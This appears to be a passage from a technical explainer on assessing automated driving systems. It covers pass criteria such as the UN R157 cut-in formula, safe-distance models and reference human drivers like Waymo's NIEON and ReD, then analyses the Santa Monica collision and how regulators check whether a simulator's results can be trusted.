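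On one of the recognition networks, the main score, the recovered fraction, stayed high even when the researchers deliberately supplied footage from a different case with a similar event. It was 0.62 for Vista and 0.64 for DrivingWorld, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 with the right footage. LPIPS did reflect the substitution, rising from 0.225 to 0.564 for Vista and from 0.261 to 0.556 for DrivingWorld. A high recovered fraction therefore shows that the video contains the right kind of event, but an investigator needs it to show the particular car that was there, in the right place. Neither score measures the gap between vehicles, which determines whether they collide.

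Both models were also working with computer-generated scenes unlike their training footage, and might do better on real video. But they would still lack information about what happened after the history ended. The recording provides that information for about a second, before other people have had time to respond to the change. After that, the recording becomes misleading. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the vehicle had slowed down, but who keeps walking in the generated video because that is what the camera recorded.

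## Deciding what counts as a pass

A test run produces measurements such as the smallest gap, the hardest braking and the speed of any impact. The assessor needs a criterion for deciding from these whether the system passes. "No collision" works badly as that criterion. In the 5-metre cut-in, even instant braking on a dry road comes too late, so every ADS that can only brake fails, and the result does not separate good systems from bad ones.

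A "no collision" criterion also allows bad driving to pass, such as Autoware's over-reactions in the Michigan cut-ins. It counts a touch at 1 mph and a crash at 29 mph as the same failure.

The assessor has to decide which collisions the automated driving system (ADS) should have avoided. The assessor can apply a fixed rule written by a regulator, check whether the vehicle kept a safe distance, or compare the ADS with a reference driver, which is a simulated human driver in the same situation.

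### The threshold in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive at up to 130 km/h. In its text UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, forbids these systems to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For cut-ins, it also gives a formula. The system must avoid the collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

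where v is the closing speed. The formula follows from adding a reaction distance to a braking distance. Suppose the vehicle keeps closing at speed v for t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a. It uses up vt before braking and v²/2a while braking, so it needs a gap of

d > vt + v²/(2a).

Dividing both sides by v turns the gap into a TTC and gives TTC > t + v/(2a). With a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, this is the regulation's formula. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres, of which 3.5 metres is for the delay and 8.3 metres is for braking. At 20 metres per second the gap is 40.3 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

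Neither constant is a physical limit, since a car can brake at about 8 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. Both came from a negotiation, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group had still not settled the terms of the formula in 2020.

The formula does not oblige the ADS to avoid a collision in the 12-metre cut-in. The regulation measures TTC when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, whereas the running example measures the gap when the car reaches the marking. At a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, the car takes 0.3 seconds to cover that distance, and the gap shrinks to 9 metres. The TTC falls from 1.2 seconds, just above the threshold, to 0.9 seconds, which is below it. The obligation would apply only if the gap at the marking exceeded 14.8 metres, the other car held its speed, and its sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72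 seconds before the measuring point.

With a formula like this, two assessors who have the same recording should reach the same verdict without arguing about what a human would have done. But the formula is rigid and has no term for the road surface. On the wet road in the example, where the tyres can deliver only 5 metres per second squared, a system with the same 0.35-second delay needs 13.5 metres, so it could hit a car that the formula requires it to avoid. Another clause requires the system to adapt its speed to bad weather, which would help by lowering the closing speed. Below the threshold, the regulation sets no required outcome, though the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

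The formula may also soon apply to fewer vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems that an authority has already approved under the new UN regulation for automated driving. For those systems, the comparison with a competent and careful human would have to replace the formula.

### Safe distances

A fixed rule for cut-ins has no bearing on a vehicle that follows the car ahead at 5 metres for an hour and is lucky. Safe-distance models deal with this by judging every moment of a drive instead of its outcome. In their simplest form, they require a vehicle to stay far enough back to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can:

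d = vτ + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c).

Here v is the speed of the vehicle behind, τ its response time and b its braking, while u and c are the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead. If the response time is 0.75 seconds, and the vehicle behind brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the one ahead at 7, two vehicles travelling at 25 metres per second need to be 26.2 metres apart. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at only 15 metres per second, the required distance rises to 54.8 metres.

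By that standard, the recorded cut-in at 20 metres was unsafe from the moment it happened. But the other driver shortened the distance, so it would be unreasonable to fail the ADS for that. The best-known model of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore requires a proper response, which is to brake until the vehicle has restored the distance. If the vehicle does so and still hits the other car, the driver who cut in is to blame under the model.

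Regulation No. 157 applies a simpler version of the same idea to ordinary following. At 60 km/h a passenger car must keep at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead. After a cut-in, it must restore that distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, except in an emergency. An ADS that braked hard for a harmless cut-in at 60 metres would fail this second requirement.

The results depend heavily on the assumed braking. If the vehicle ahead is assumed to brake at up to 8 metres per second squared instead of 7, the safe distance between two vehicles travelling at 25 metres per second grows from 26.2 metres to 31.8, and a drive that passed may now fail. Assuming the worst about other drivers has its own drawback, because they cut in more often when an ADS leaves very long gaps on a busy motorway.

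### Two drivers in one regulation

Testers can use an annex to Regulation No. 157 to decide whether a collision was preventable. They simulate a competent and careful driver in the same scenario, and the collision counts as preventable if that driver avoids it. The annex describes two models of such a driver, and UNECE allows testers to use either as guidance.

One of them, the reactive driver, only brakes, and only once the danger is plain:

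1. The driver notices the other car when its centre has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
2. Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds.
3. Starting to brake takes another 0.75 seconds.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking. If full braking came at once, the driver would need another 6.6 metres, or 18.1 metres in total. Because braking builds up gradually, the total is 21 metres. Repeating this calculation over a range of speeds gives the boundary around which the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association concentrates its tests.

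Most of the difference between the reactive driver's 21 metres and the formula's 11.8 comes from when each gap is measured, so comparing the two figures directly exaggerates how much more the regulation demands of a machine than of a person. The driver's gap is measured when the other car has drifted 0.375 metres, and the formula's when that car's tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane moves 0.725 metres sideways between those two points. At 1 metre per second this takes 0.725 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 7.25 metres. The reactive driver therefore needs 13.7 metres at the formula's measuring point, only 1.9 more than the formula.

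Changing the sideways speed can reverse the comparison. These gaps are the ones there would be at the formula's measuring point if the tested vehicle had not yet braked:

| Sideways speed of the other car | Gap the reactive driver needs | Gap above which the formula requires avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 6.5 m | 11.8 m |
| 1 m/s | 13.7 m | 11.8 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 16.1 m | 11.8 m |
| 2 m/s | 17.3 m | No requirement, because the movement is visible for only 0.55 s |

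In a quick cut-in at 1.5 metres per second, the ADS has to avoid some collisions that the reactive driver could not. This fits the expectation in the annex that a system can prevent some collisions that are "unpreventable" by human standards. In a slow drift at 0.5 metres per second, the reactive driver starts braking before the measuring point, and the formula does not account for that extra warning. An ADS could therefore hit a car that drifted in 10 metres ahead and still satisfy the formula, despite having done worse than the regulation's model of a careful human.

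The annex's other model, the anticipating driver, brakes early and in proportion to the danger. If the two vehicles are on course to collide, this driver responds to the first sideways movement and starts braking 0.75 seconds later. A danger score from 0 to 1 sets the braking between a comfortable 4 metres per second squared and a maximum of 6. At the speeds in the example, the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres before braking starts, after which comfortable braking needs 12.5 metres and maximum braking 8.3. A gap of 20 metres or more therefore scores 0, and one below 15.8 metres scores 1. A gap of 18 metres scores 0.48, so the driver brakes at about 5 metres per second squared.

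In the 12-metre cut-in, the gap is 20 metres when the other car begins to move over. The anticipating driver starts braking with 12.5 metres left and needs 10.7, so the vehicles stay nearly 2 metres apart. The reactive driver can brake harder but starts more than three quarters of a second later, with under 5 metres left, and hits the other car at a speed difference of about 8.4 metres per second.

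Suppose that an ADS has just collided with the other car in this cut-in on a dry road. The verdict depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | Fail | The vehicles touched |
| Formula in Regulation No. 157 | No breach | The TTC was 0.9 s, below the 1.18 s threshold |
| Safe distance | Depends on the response | The other driver removed the distance, but the ADS still had to brake properly |
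| Reactive driver | Unpreventable | The model driver also collides |
| Anticipating driver | Preventable | The model driver stays nearly 2 m clear |

The assessor should require the criterion in writing before the runs, because a manufacturer that chose it after seeing the results could defend almost any outcome. The anticipating driver is the better of the two standards for an ADS, which monitors the next lane continuously and does not need to wait for a 0.375-metre drift.

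### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Both of the regulation's reference drivers have fixed response times. Real people respond sooner to some events than to others, and Waymo built its reference driver, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), around this. NIEON represents someone who is sober, awake and looking at the right place when a conflict begins. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes distracted, for example by a phone.

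In NIEON, response time rises linearly with the "ramp-up time", which is roughly how long the situation takes to change from ordinary to clearly dangerous. The model driver therefore responds faster to a car that swerves across suddenly than to one that drifts over, which leaves the driver unsure for longer. The line's starting value, or intercept, sets how strict the test is. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), changing the intercept is conceptually similar to choosing a different percentile of the human population. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, if the intercept is 0.2 seconds higher, the model driver needs 2 more metres, so the ADS no longer has to handle some cut-ins to pass.

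Waymo uses the model in its collision avoidance testing programme, which *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described in an earlier form. Some scenarios come from public-road and test-track logs, and engineers create others in simulation. In each scenario, another road user starts a conflict, and Waymo tests both the ADS and the reference driver on it. By 2022 the company was comparing the two on collisions and, separately, on collisions that cause injury. Under the second measure, braking hard before an unavoidable impact can still improve the ADS's result.

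In the Chandler reconstructions, Waymo's ADS prevented 12 collisions and the human model prevented 10. These totals would satisfy a requirement that the ADS do at least as well as the model overall. They would not be enough for a safety case claiming that the ADS avoids every collision a competent driver would avoid, because the 12 might not include all of the 10. An assessor checking that claim needs the results for each collision.

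Waymo also sets the intercept itself and says it bases the value on the minimum level of acceptable risk, which is a judgment about safety policy rather than a finding about human reactions. An assessor can test how much the result depends on the intercept by asking for its value and repeating the comparison with a faster driver. If the ADS passes against one driver but fails against another who reacts 0.1 seconds faster, the safety case should include both results.

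### The 2026 reference driver

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a successor called ReD, short for Reference Driver. NIEON mainly models when a person responds. ReD also models what the person does, whether braking, swerving or both, and keeps updating that choice as the situation develops. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the research behind it, by Delft University of Technology and Waymo. The simulated driver repeats four steps:

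1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast that size is growing. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed. A car 1.9 metres wide, approaching at 10 metres per second, widens in the driver's view by about 0.3 degrees per second at 60 metres and 7.6 at 12 metres.
2. It imagines several ways in which the other vehicle might move. At first these mostly follow the rules of the road, but if the vehicle breaks a rule, the driver stops assuming that it will obey.
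3. It adds up "surprise", a measure of how badly its current plan fits what it now expects. Until the total reaches a threshold, the driver carries on with the plan.
4. Once the total passes the threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best, weighing collisions and their severity against progress, lane position, safety margins and smooth control. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

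Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. They report that the model closely reproduces the human data, including when people responded and which manoeuvre they chose. The result for the third situation is the most convincing, because they had not tuned the model to it.

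That evidence describes how people drive, but a pass criterion has to be based on how they should drive. A model could accurately reproduce a group of mediocre drivers and still be a lenient benchmark. Someone still has to decide which settings make the simulated driver "careful and competent", much as someone has to choose NIEON's intercept.

Waymo describes ReD as fully automated, without hand-coded rules, so that it could run on thousands of scenarios. In the published version, however, Schumann and colleagues wrote the traffic norms, such as staying in lane or yielding, separately for each situation. They consider a general version feasible but did not build one. Waymo's internal model may since have become more general. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can examine it, but a company that certifies vehicles for a fee may need separate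 permission to use it.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, and a dispute followed over how a good human driver would have done in the same situation.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the girl came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the vehicle detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) points out that this was Waymo's earlier model, not ReD.

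Waymo's statement gives no response time, braking level or range of outcomes, but simple mechanics can roughly estimate the difference in response time that the claim implies. Suppose that both drivers approached at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) and braked at 8 metres per second squared. Slowing to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres, so the human started braking 2 metres later, which is about a quarter of a second at that speed. That is a believable advantage for software over a person. But it is a small advantage to base a single figure on, because if the human had responded a tenth of a second sooner or later, the impact speed would have been about 12 or 16 mph rather than 14.

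Critics mainly object to the vehicle's 17 mph speed and don't dispute the 14 mph figure. They argue that a careful driver outside a school at drop-off time would already have slowed down. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA frames the question as whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" given the hour, the nearby school and the children present. The agency also lists a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area.

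Driving a few miles per hour slower would have made a large difference. Braking distance depends on the change in the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes more distance (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). If the vehicle had been doing 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, the same response and braking would have stopped it before it reached her. Even the slower human driver would probably have stopped in time from 12 mph, between 0.5 and 1.6 metres short of her, given the braking assumed above and a response time between half a second and one second.

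So the ADS does better than an attentive human who arrives at 17 mph but worse than one who arrives at 12 mph. This is the moment-of-divergence problem from "Replaying a recorded event with one thing changed". Waymo's comparison gives the human driver the vehicle's approach speed, so it tests only the emergency response. It tests that fairly, and the result is probably right. But it cannot show that the vehicle drove as a careful person would have, because it takes the approach speed as given, and the critics question the choice of that speed.

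The fixed rules described above would not have settled the matter either. Regulation No. 157 requires a lane-keeping system travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but only if the pedestrian is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h. The regulation also does not apply to American robotaxis. But it does require "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians when a critical situation could become imminent, which is close to what the critics wanted from Waymo.

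The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March, contain some support for both sides. The speed limit where the vehicle struck the girl was 25 mph, so 17 mph was well within it. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The vehicle had also just dropped off a passenger in front of the school before turning into the street, so it had passed plenty of evidence that this was drop-off time.

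*NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, an article from the local news site Santa Monica Next, infers that the vehicle was probably breaking the 15 mph limit moments before. That is possible, but the preliminary findings give only one speed, the 17 mph before braking. A vehicle leaving the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph in the remaining distance with a moderate acceleration of 1 to 2 metres per second squared. The vehicle's log would show whether it was speeding in the zone or accelerated after leaving it. Accelerating past a line of cars outside a school would probably weaken Waymo's case, even if it was legal.

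The investigators describe the scene a little differently from the early accounts of a double-parked SUV. Video showed five vehicles queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out through the right rear door of the last one, on the far side from the Waymo vehicle, and ran across between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo vehicle's sensors may therefore have had no view of her until she entered the road. But the queue was visible, and a driver familiar with schools would expect children to get out of the waiting cars. She was struck near the front right headlight, after crossing most of the vehicle's width, so a vehicle arriving slightly later might have missed her.

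By September 2026 the NTSB had not published a probable cause. NHTSA's investigation covers how the ADS is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and what it did after the impact.

Waymo presents ReD as able to anticipate risks and avoid entering a conflict at all, but the three situations in its published validation all involve other vehicles, and none has a pedestrian hidden behind a queue. To use ReD to resolve the dispute, an assessor would first have to compare it with how people drive past schools at drop-off time, and then start the simulated driver at the turn into the street and let it choose its own speed.

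## Checking that the simulation can be believed

In simulation, the 12-metre cut-in on a dry road ends with 1.75 metres to spare. Before relying on that figure, the assessor must check whether the real vehicle would also have avoided the other car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the reality gap, the difference between a system's behaviour in a test environment and on the road, can undermine a verdict. If the simulator is easier than the road, the ADS passes tests that it would fail on the road, which creates false confidence. A simulator that is too hard creates false alarms, and engineers then look for faults that the vehicle doesn't have. Approval rules therefore require the manufacturer to show that its simulator is credible, meaning fit for the conclusion drawn from it.

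### How a small error changes a verdict

In the simulated run, the ADS brakes after 0.4 seconds at 8 metres per second squared, and the other car holds its speed. Each row of the table changes one of the simulator's assumptions:

| Source of error | In the simulator | On the road | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | The camera software sees a clean image of the other car | Low sun delays detection by 0.2 s | Collision at 2 m/s |
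| Vehicle dynamics | The tyres deliver 8 m/s² | Worn tyres deliver 6 m/s² | Collision at 2 m/s |
| Other road users | The other driver holds speed | The other driver brakes at 2 m/s² when the ADS does | Collision at 2 m/s |
| Timing | The simulator waits for the software to finish each calculation | A busy on-board computer sends the braking command 0.1 s late | Clear by 0.75 m |
| Randomness in the software | One run, with the usual delay | The delay varies from run to run | Collision whenever the delay exceeds 0.575 s |

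Three of these errors lead to a collision at the same speed, so the outcome alone would not show which part of the simulator to correct. A simulation with random elements has to be run repeatedly, and a few runs may not be enough. If 5% of runs are slow enough to cause a collision, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will include none of them.

The detection error delays braking. In the simulator, the ADS starts braking with 8 metres left and needs 6.25 metres to avoid a collision. On the road, it starts braking 0.2 seconds later. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that delay shortens the gap by 2 metres, so the ADS has only 6 metres left and hits the other car.

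At a 20-metre gap, the same error reduces the clearance from 9.75 metres to 7.75. The error changes the verdict only for gaps between 10.25 and 12.25 metres. If the manufacturer tests every whole-metre gap from 5 to 60, the simulator gives the right verdict in 54 of 56 cases, and the manufacturer could truthfully report 96% agreement with road results. But both wrong verdicts are false passes at the boundary between safe and unsafe cut-ins, where the assessor most needs the simulator to be right.

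### Stating the claim and validating the parts

Part of an annex to the European Commission's 2022 approval rules covers the credibility of simulation. The manufacturer must describe the objective of the test and justify why the expected difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for that objective. The UN regulation on driver control assistance, which covers systems that a driver must supervise, has an annex on the same subject.

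The claim comes first because it determines which errors matter. If the manufacturer claims only that a software update does not make the ADS brake later, the comparison can still be right when the simulator omits the same 0.2-second delay for both versions. But if the claim is that the ADS avoids every cut-in at 11 metres or more, that omission makes the simulation useless as evidence for cut-ins near 11 metres.

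The manufacturer then checks the simulator for programming mistakes and numerical errors. For example, a simulator that updates only every 0.1 seconds can start the braking up to a metre too late. The manufacturer must also run a sensitivity analysis, which shows how strongly each input affects the result. In the cut-in, another 0.1 seconds of delay adds 1 metre to the gap the ADS needs, and a drop in braking from 8 to 7 metres per second squared adds 0.9 metres. The manufacturer therefore needs to measure both the delay and the braking rate carefully.

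Validation compares the simulator with reality. The Commission allows the manufacturer to validate the models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately, in combination or as a complete system. Validating only the complete system is risky because errors can cancel out. Suppose a simulator leaves out the 0.2 seconds of detection time but also underestimates the braking, at 6.06 metres per second squared instead of 8. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it correctly predicts that the ADS needs 12.25 metres. At 20 metres per second, it overestimates the distance, predicting 41 metres instead of 37. At 5 metres per second, it predicts 4.1 metres instead of 4.6, which makes the ADS look safer than it is. Separate tests of detection time and braking would expose both errors.

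The Commission's annex sets no numerical limit for accuracy. The manufacturer defines the threshold and then shows that the simulator meets it. The authority assesses the documents and can choose to carry out physical tests. This flexibility makes sense because simulators have very different uses, but it means the assessor has to examine the threshold as closely as the result.

### Comparing matched virtual and physical runs

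Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, does set numerical limits. Its protocol covers driver assistance rather than the approval of an ADS, but an assessor could use the same procedure. According to Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer compares its simulator with its own physical tests and documents the set-up.
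2. It uses the simulator to predict the rating for each combination of speeds and positions.
3. Euro NCAP picks some of these combinations at random, after it has received the predictions.
4. The manufacturer supplies the simulated data for those cases, and Euro NCAP runs the same cases physically.
5. Software compares the two sets of results. At least 75% of the cases in each group of scenarios must match, or Euro NCAP rejects the simulation evidence for that group.

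If the results do not match well enough, the manufacturer may be able to simulate the cases again. The best feature of the procedure is that the cases are chosen after the predictions, so the manufacturer cannot tune the simulator to them in advance. The number of cases still matters. A simulator that matches the track results only 60% of the time has about a 32% chance of matching at least six of eight random cases and being accepted.

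In the March 2025 version, Euro NCAP marked these tolerances as needing confirmation:

| Group of scenarios | TTC when automatic braking starts | Remaining distance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road user ahead, in line with the vehicle | ±0.2 s | ±1 m | ±1 m/s |
| Turning across another road user's path | ±0.2 s | No limit | ±1 m/s |
| Road user crossing from the side | ±0.25 s | No limit | ±1 m/s |

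The simulation and the physical test need the same definition of when braking starts. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) identifies that moment from the recorded acceleration, beginning with the first point where deceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared.

Under the first row's limits, a simulator that omits the 0.2 seconds would only just pass the braking test, since the TTC at the start of braking is 0.8 seconds in simulation and 0.6 on the track. But the cut-in would fail to match because the remaining distance is wrong by 1.75 metres and the impact speed by 2 metres per second. The other two groups have no limit on remaining distance, so the same simulator can count as a match if the vehicle stops in time both in simulation and on the track.

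Euro NCAP also compares the two acceleration curves, using a score defined in an ISO technical specification. Before calculating the score, the software shifts the curves so that braking starts at the same moment in both. This tests the braking model well, but it removes any difference in delay. In what the protocol calls the extended range, the curve score is the only criterion, so a difference in delay alone would not be detected.

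The limits are also the same for optimistic and pessimistic errors. A simulated run that stops half a metre short counts as matching a track run that ends in contact at 0.9 metres per second, as long as braking starts at about the same time. That may be accurate enough for a consumer rating, but an assessor deciding whether the ADS avoids collisions should treat the simulated run as a false pass.

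### Quantifying the error

Matched runs show how large the simulator's errors were in the cases tested. To allow for errors in other cases, the Commission requires the manufacturer to estimate the uncertainty in the input data and in the model's parameters and structure, and to calculate the combined effect of these uncertainties on the result. The manufacturer then adds a safety margin that reflects this uncertainty.

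Suppose that tests put the delay between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds and the braking between 7 and 8 metres per second squared. The ADS then needs a gap of 10.25 metres in the best case and 13.14 metres in the worst. If the simulator uses the best-case values, the assessor should therefore accept a pass only when it shows at least 2.9 metres of clearance. The 12-metre run is unresolved because it shows only 1.75 metres. The manufacturer can test it on a track, or measure the delay and braking more precisely to narrow the range.

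Repeating the simulation helps only with real variation, such as a delay that differs from run to run, and not with an unknown such as the tyre grip. Regulators have not agreed on how large the safety margins should be. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), a report on a workshop about other vehicle rules, lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the matters still to be agreed.

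A simulator with a known error can still improve an estimate based on track tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a method called Sim2Val, which does this with a statistical technique known as control variates. Suppose a manufacturer simulates 10,000 cut-ins and runs a random 50 of them on a track. Write T for the average clearance of the 50 on the track, S for their average in simulation and S′ for the simulated average of all 10,000. The corrected estimate is

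T − c(S − S′),

where c sets the strength of the correction. If T is 2.1 metres, S is 3.9, S′ is 3.5 and c is 1, the estimate is 1.7 metres. The simulator is far too optimistic, but it correctly shows that the 50 cases were easier than average. With the best choice of c and a correlation of 0.9 between the simulated and real clearances, the 50 track runs are worth about 260 uncorrected ones. The method does not work if the manufacturer picks the 50 cases for convenience, because they may not represent the rest.

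### Staying within the validated range

A simulator that is accurate on dry asphalt may be badly wrong on snow. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, use the term "validity domain" for the conditions under which a model is accurate enough. They propose writing down this domain as a contract, with an assumption about the conditions and a guarantee about the accuracy. The test gets a contract as well, stating the conditions it will produce and the accuracy it needs. If Aₘ and Gₘ are the model's assumption and guarantee, and Aₜ and Gₜ are those of the test, the model is suitable if

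Aₜ ⊆ Aₘ and Gₘ ⊆ Gₜ.

The model must cover every condition in the test and be at least as accurate as the test requires. Suppose a vehicle model predicts braking distance to within 0.3 metres on dry roads at 10 to 30 metres per second. It is suitable for a dry cut-in at 25 metres per second that requires accuracy to within 0.5 metres, but not for the same cut-in on a wet road.

A run can also leave the validity domain partway through. If engineers validated the tyre model only for braking in a straight line and the ADS swerves, the rest of the run is unreliable. Braun and colleagues propose using the contracts to generate monitors that detect this. They acknowledge that contracts take more effort to handle as the number of conditions grows, and that connecting several models can introduce new errors even if each model is valid.

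Lambertenghi and colleagues report that the UN guidelines that preceded the new global rules recommend comparing virtual and physical results and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. GlobalAutoRegs lists a July 2024 draft that turned the guidelines into credibility provisions for those rules. In the running example, a manufacturer with matched runs at 10 and 15 metres could probably justify a conclusion about 12 metres, since the physics of braking is the same, but matched runs on dry asphalt would not justify a conclusion about snow.

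The validated range can also shrink after an update. If the developer retrains the camera software, old measurements of its detection time no longer apply, although tyre measurements still do. The Commission requires the manufacturer to store every version of the simulator used for certification and to trace each result to the version that produced it, so that an assessor can tell which evidence a change affects.

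### What research on the reality gap has measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and analysed 235 studies that measured the reality gap or tried to reduce it. They divide each test set-up into six components: the road and weather, other road users, perception, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, the brakes and steering, and the computer with its driving software. They record whether each component is real, simulated or in between, and do the same for the reference used to check the results. Set-ups that share a label, such as "digital twin", can differ in which components are real.

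Perception received the most attention, with 84 studies addressing it alone. None treated the vehicle's estimate of its own position as the main aspect of the gap between simulation and reality. An error in that estimate could still change the cut-in, for instance if the ADS places itself half a metre too far to one side and misjudges which lane the other car is entering.

Of the 235 studies, 179 tried to reduce the gap:

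| Method | Studies | What it could improve in the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Adding real equipment to the simulation | 56 | The delay of the on-board computer and the response of the brakes |
| Generating more realistic images or scenes | 41 | The appearance of the other car |
| Modelling how other road users behave | 29 | The other driver's reaction when the ADS brakes |
| Reconstructing scenes from recordings or crash evidence | 28 | The speeds, gaps and road layout |
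| Modelling the physics of sensors | 28 | The effect of spray on lidar |
| Adapting driving software or vehicle models to the real vehicle | 13 | The match between commanded and actual braking |

These figures show what researchers have tried, but they don't support ranking the methods by how well they work, because only 99 of the 179 studies compared results directly with reality and 15 had no substantive evaluation. The survey also excludes industrial reports, so it may miss manufacturers' own evidence.

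Reducing a measured gap between simulation and reality makes the claim more reliable only if the simulation error changes what the ADS does and that change affects the verdict. More realistic images would not help with the cut-in if the missing 0.2 seconds came from a slow computer. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 61 studies with measurements from at least two of four areas (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), but only three that covered all four. Even those three did not necessarily trace an error from the sensors to the verdict.

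Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of paired runs that report every combination of verdicts. An invented set of 100 matched cut-ins shows why a single agreement figure is not enough:

| | No collision on the track | Collision on the track |
|---|---|---|
| No collision in simulation | 88 | 4 |
| Collision in simulation | 2 | 6 |

The simulator agrees with the track in 94% of cases but misses four of the ten real collisions. Such tables are rare, since only eight of the 235 studies report a pass, fail or disengagement rate. The Michigan track runs with the Lincoln come fairly close to a matched comparison, but the traffic was virtual, so they could not show whether the car's sensors would have detected real vehicles.

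### Perception error models

Producing realistic camera, radar and lidar signals takes a great deal of computing, and the ADS then has to process them. A perception error model skips both steps. It takes the true positions of the surrounding objects and adds the kinds of mistakes that the real system makes. If W is the true scene, S the sensors and P the perception software, a full simulation computes P(S(W)). The error model replaces this with

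W + E,

where E is a random error, such as a missed car or a position that is wrong by half a metre. The part of the ADS that plans the driving then responds to the altered scene. The Michigan simulations gave Autoware exact positions, so a model of this kind could have shown how much its crash rate would rise with realistic mistakes.

Developers build the model by comparing what the system reported in recorded traffic with what was actually there. The modelled errors have to depend on the object's distance, direction, size and type, and on whether something else partly hides it. Even details that the planner never uses, such as a car's colour or material, can matter.

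The simulated errors also have to be correlated over time. Suppose the system misses the other car in 20% of camera frames, at ten frames per second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the car in five particular consecutive frames is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 8. The gap shrinks by 5 metres during such a half-second failure. A model with independent errors would have the same average error rate but would make these failures about 400 times too rare.

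Perception error models are well suited to testing how a planner handles known perception errors. They also make it practical to run enough emergency braking cases to estimate how often rare collisions happen. But they cannot reveal errors of a kind absent from the recordings, and they become outdated when the sensors or perception software change. Good average accuracy is not enough either, because researchers have constructed errors that score well on standard perception measures but still make a planner fail. An assessor should therefore accept such a model as evidence about the planner, and ask for separate evidence that the real sensors can detect a car cutting in.

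### Choosing the test environment

Simulation has practical advantages beyond the number of cases it can run. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, point out that engineers can use it before a prototype exists and can run it faster or slower than real time. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real equipment such as the on-board computer receives simulated inputs. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real vehicle drives among virtual traffic. Each environment can settle different questions about the cut-in:

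| Environment | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Which combinations of gap, speed and grip are close to the limit | Whether the real sensors, computer and brakes perform as modelled |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Whether the on-board computer sends the braking command in time | Tyre grip, and usually what the sensors would detect |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | How the real vehicle brakes and steers, without risking a second vehicle | Whether the sensors would detect a real car there |
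| Test track | Whether the complete vehicle detects and avoids a physical target | How real drivers behave, and the many cases nobody has time to stage |
| Public road | How the vehicle copes with ordinary traffic and how other drivers react to it | Rare or dangerous events, and exact repeats |

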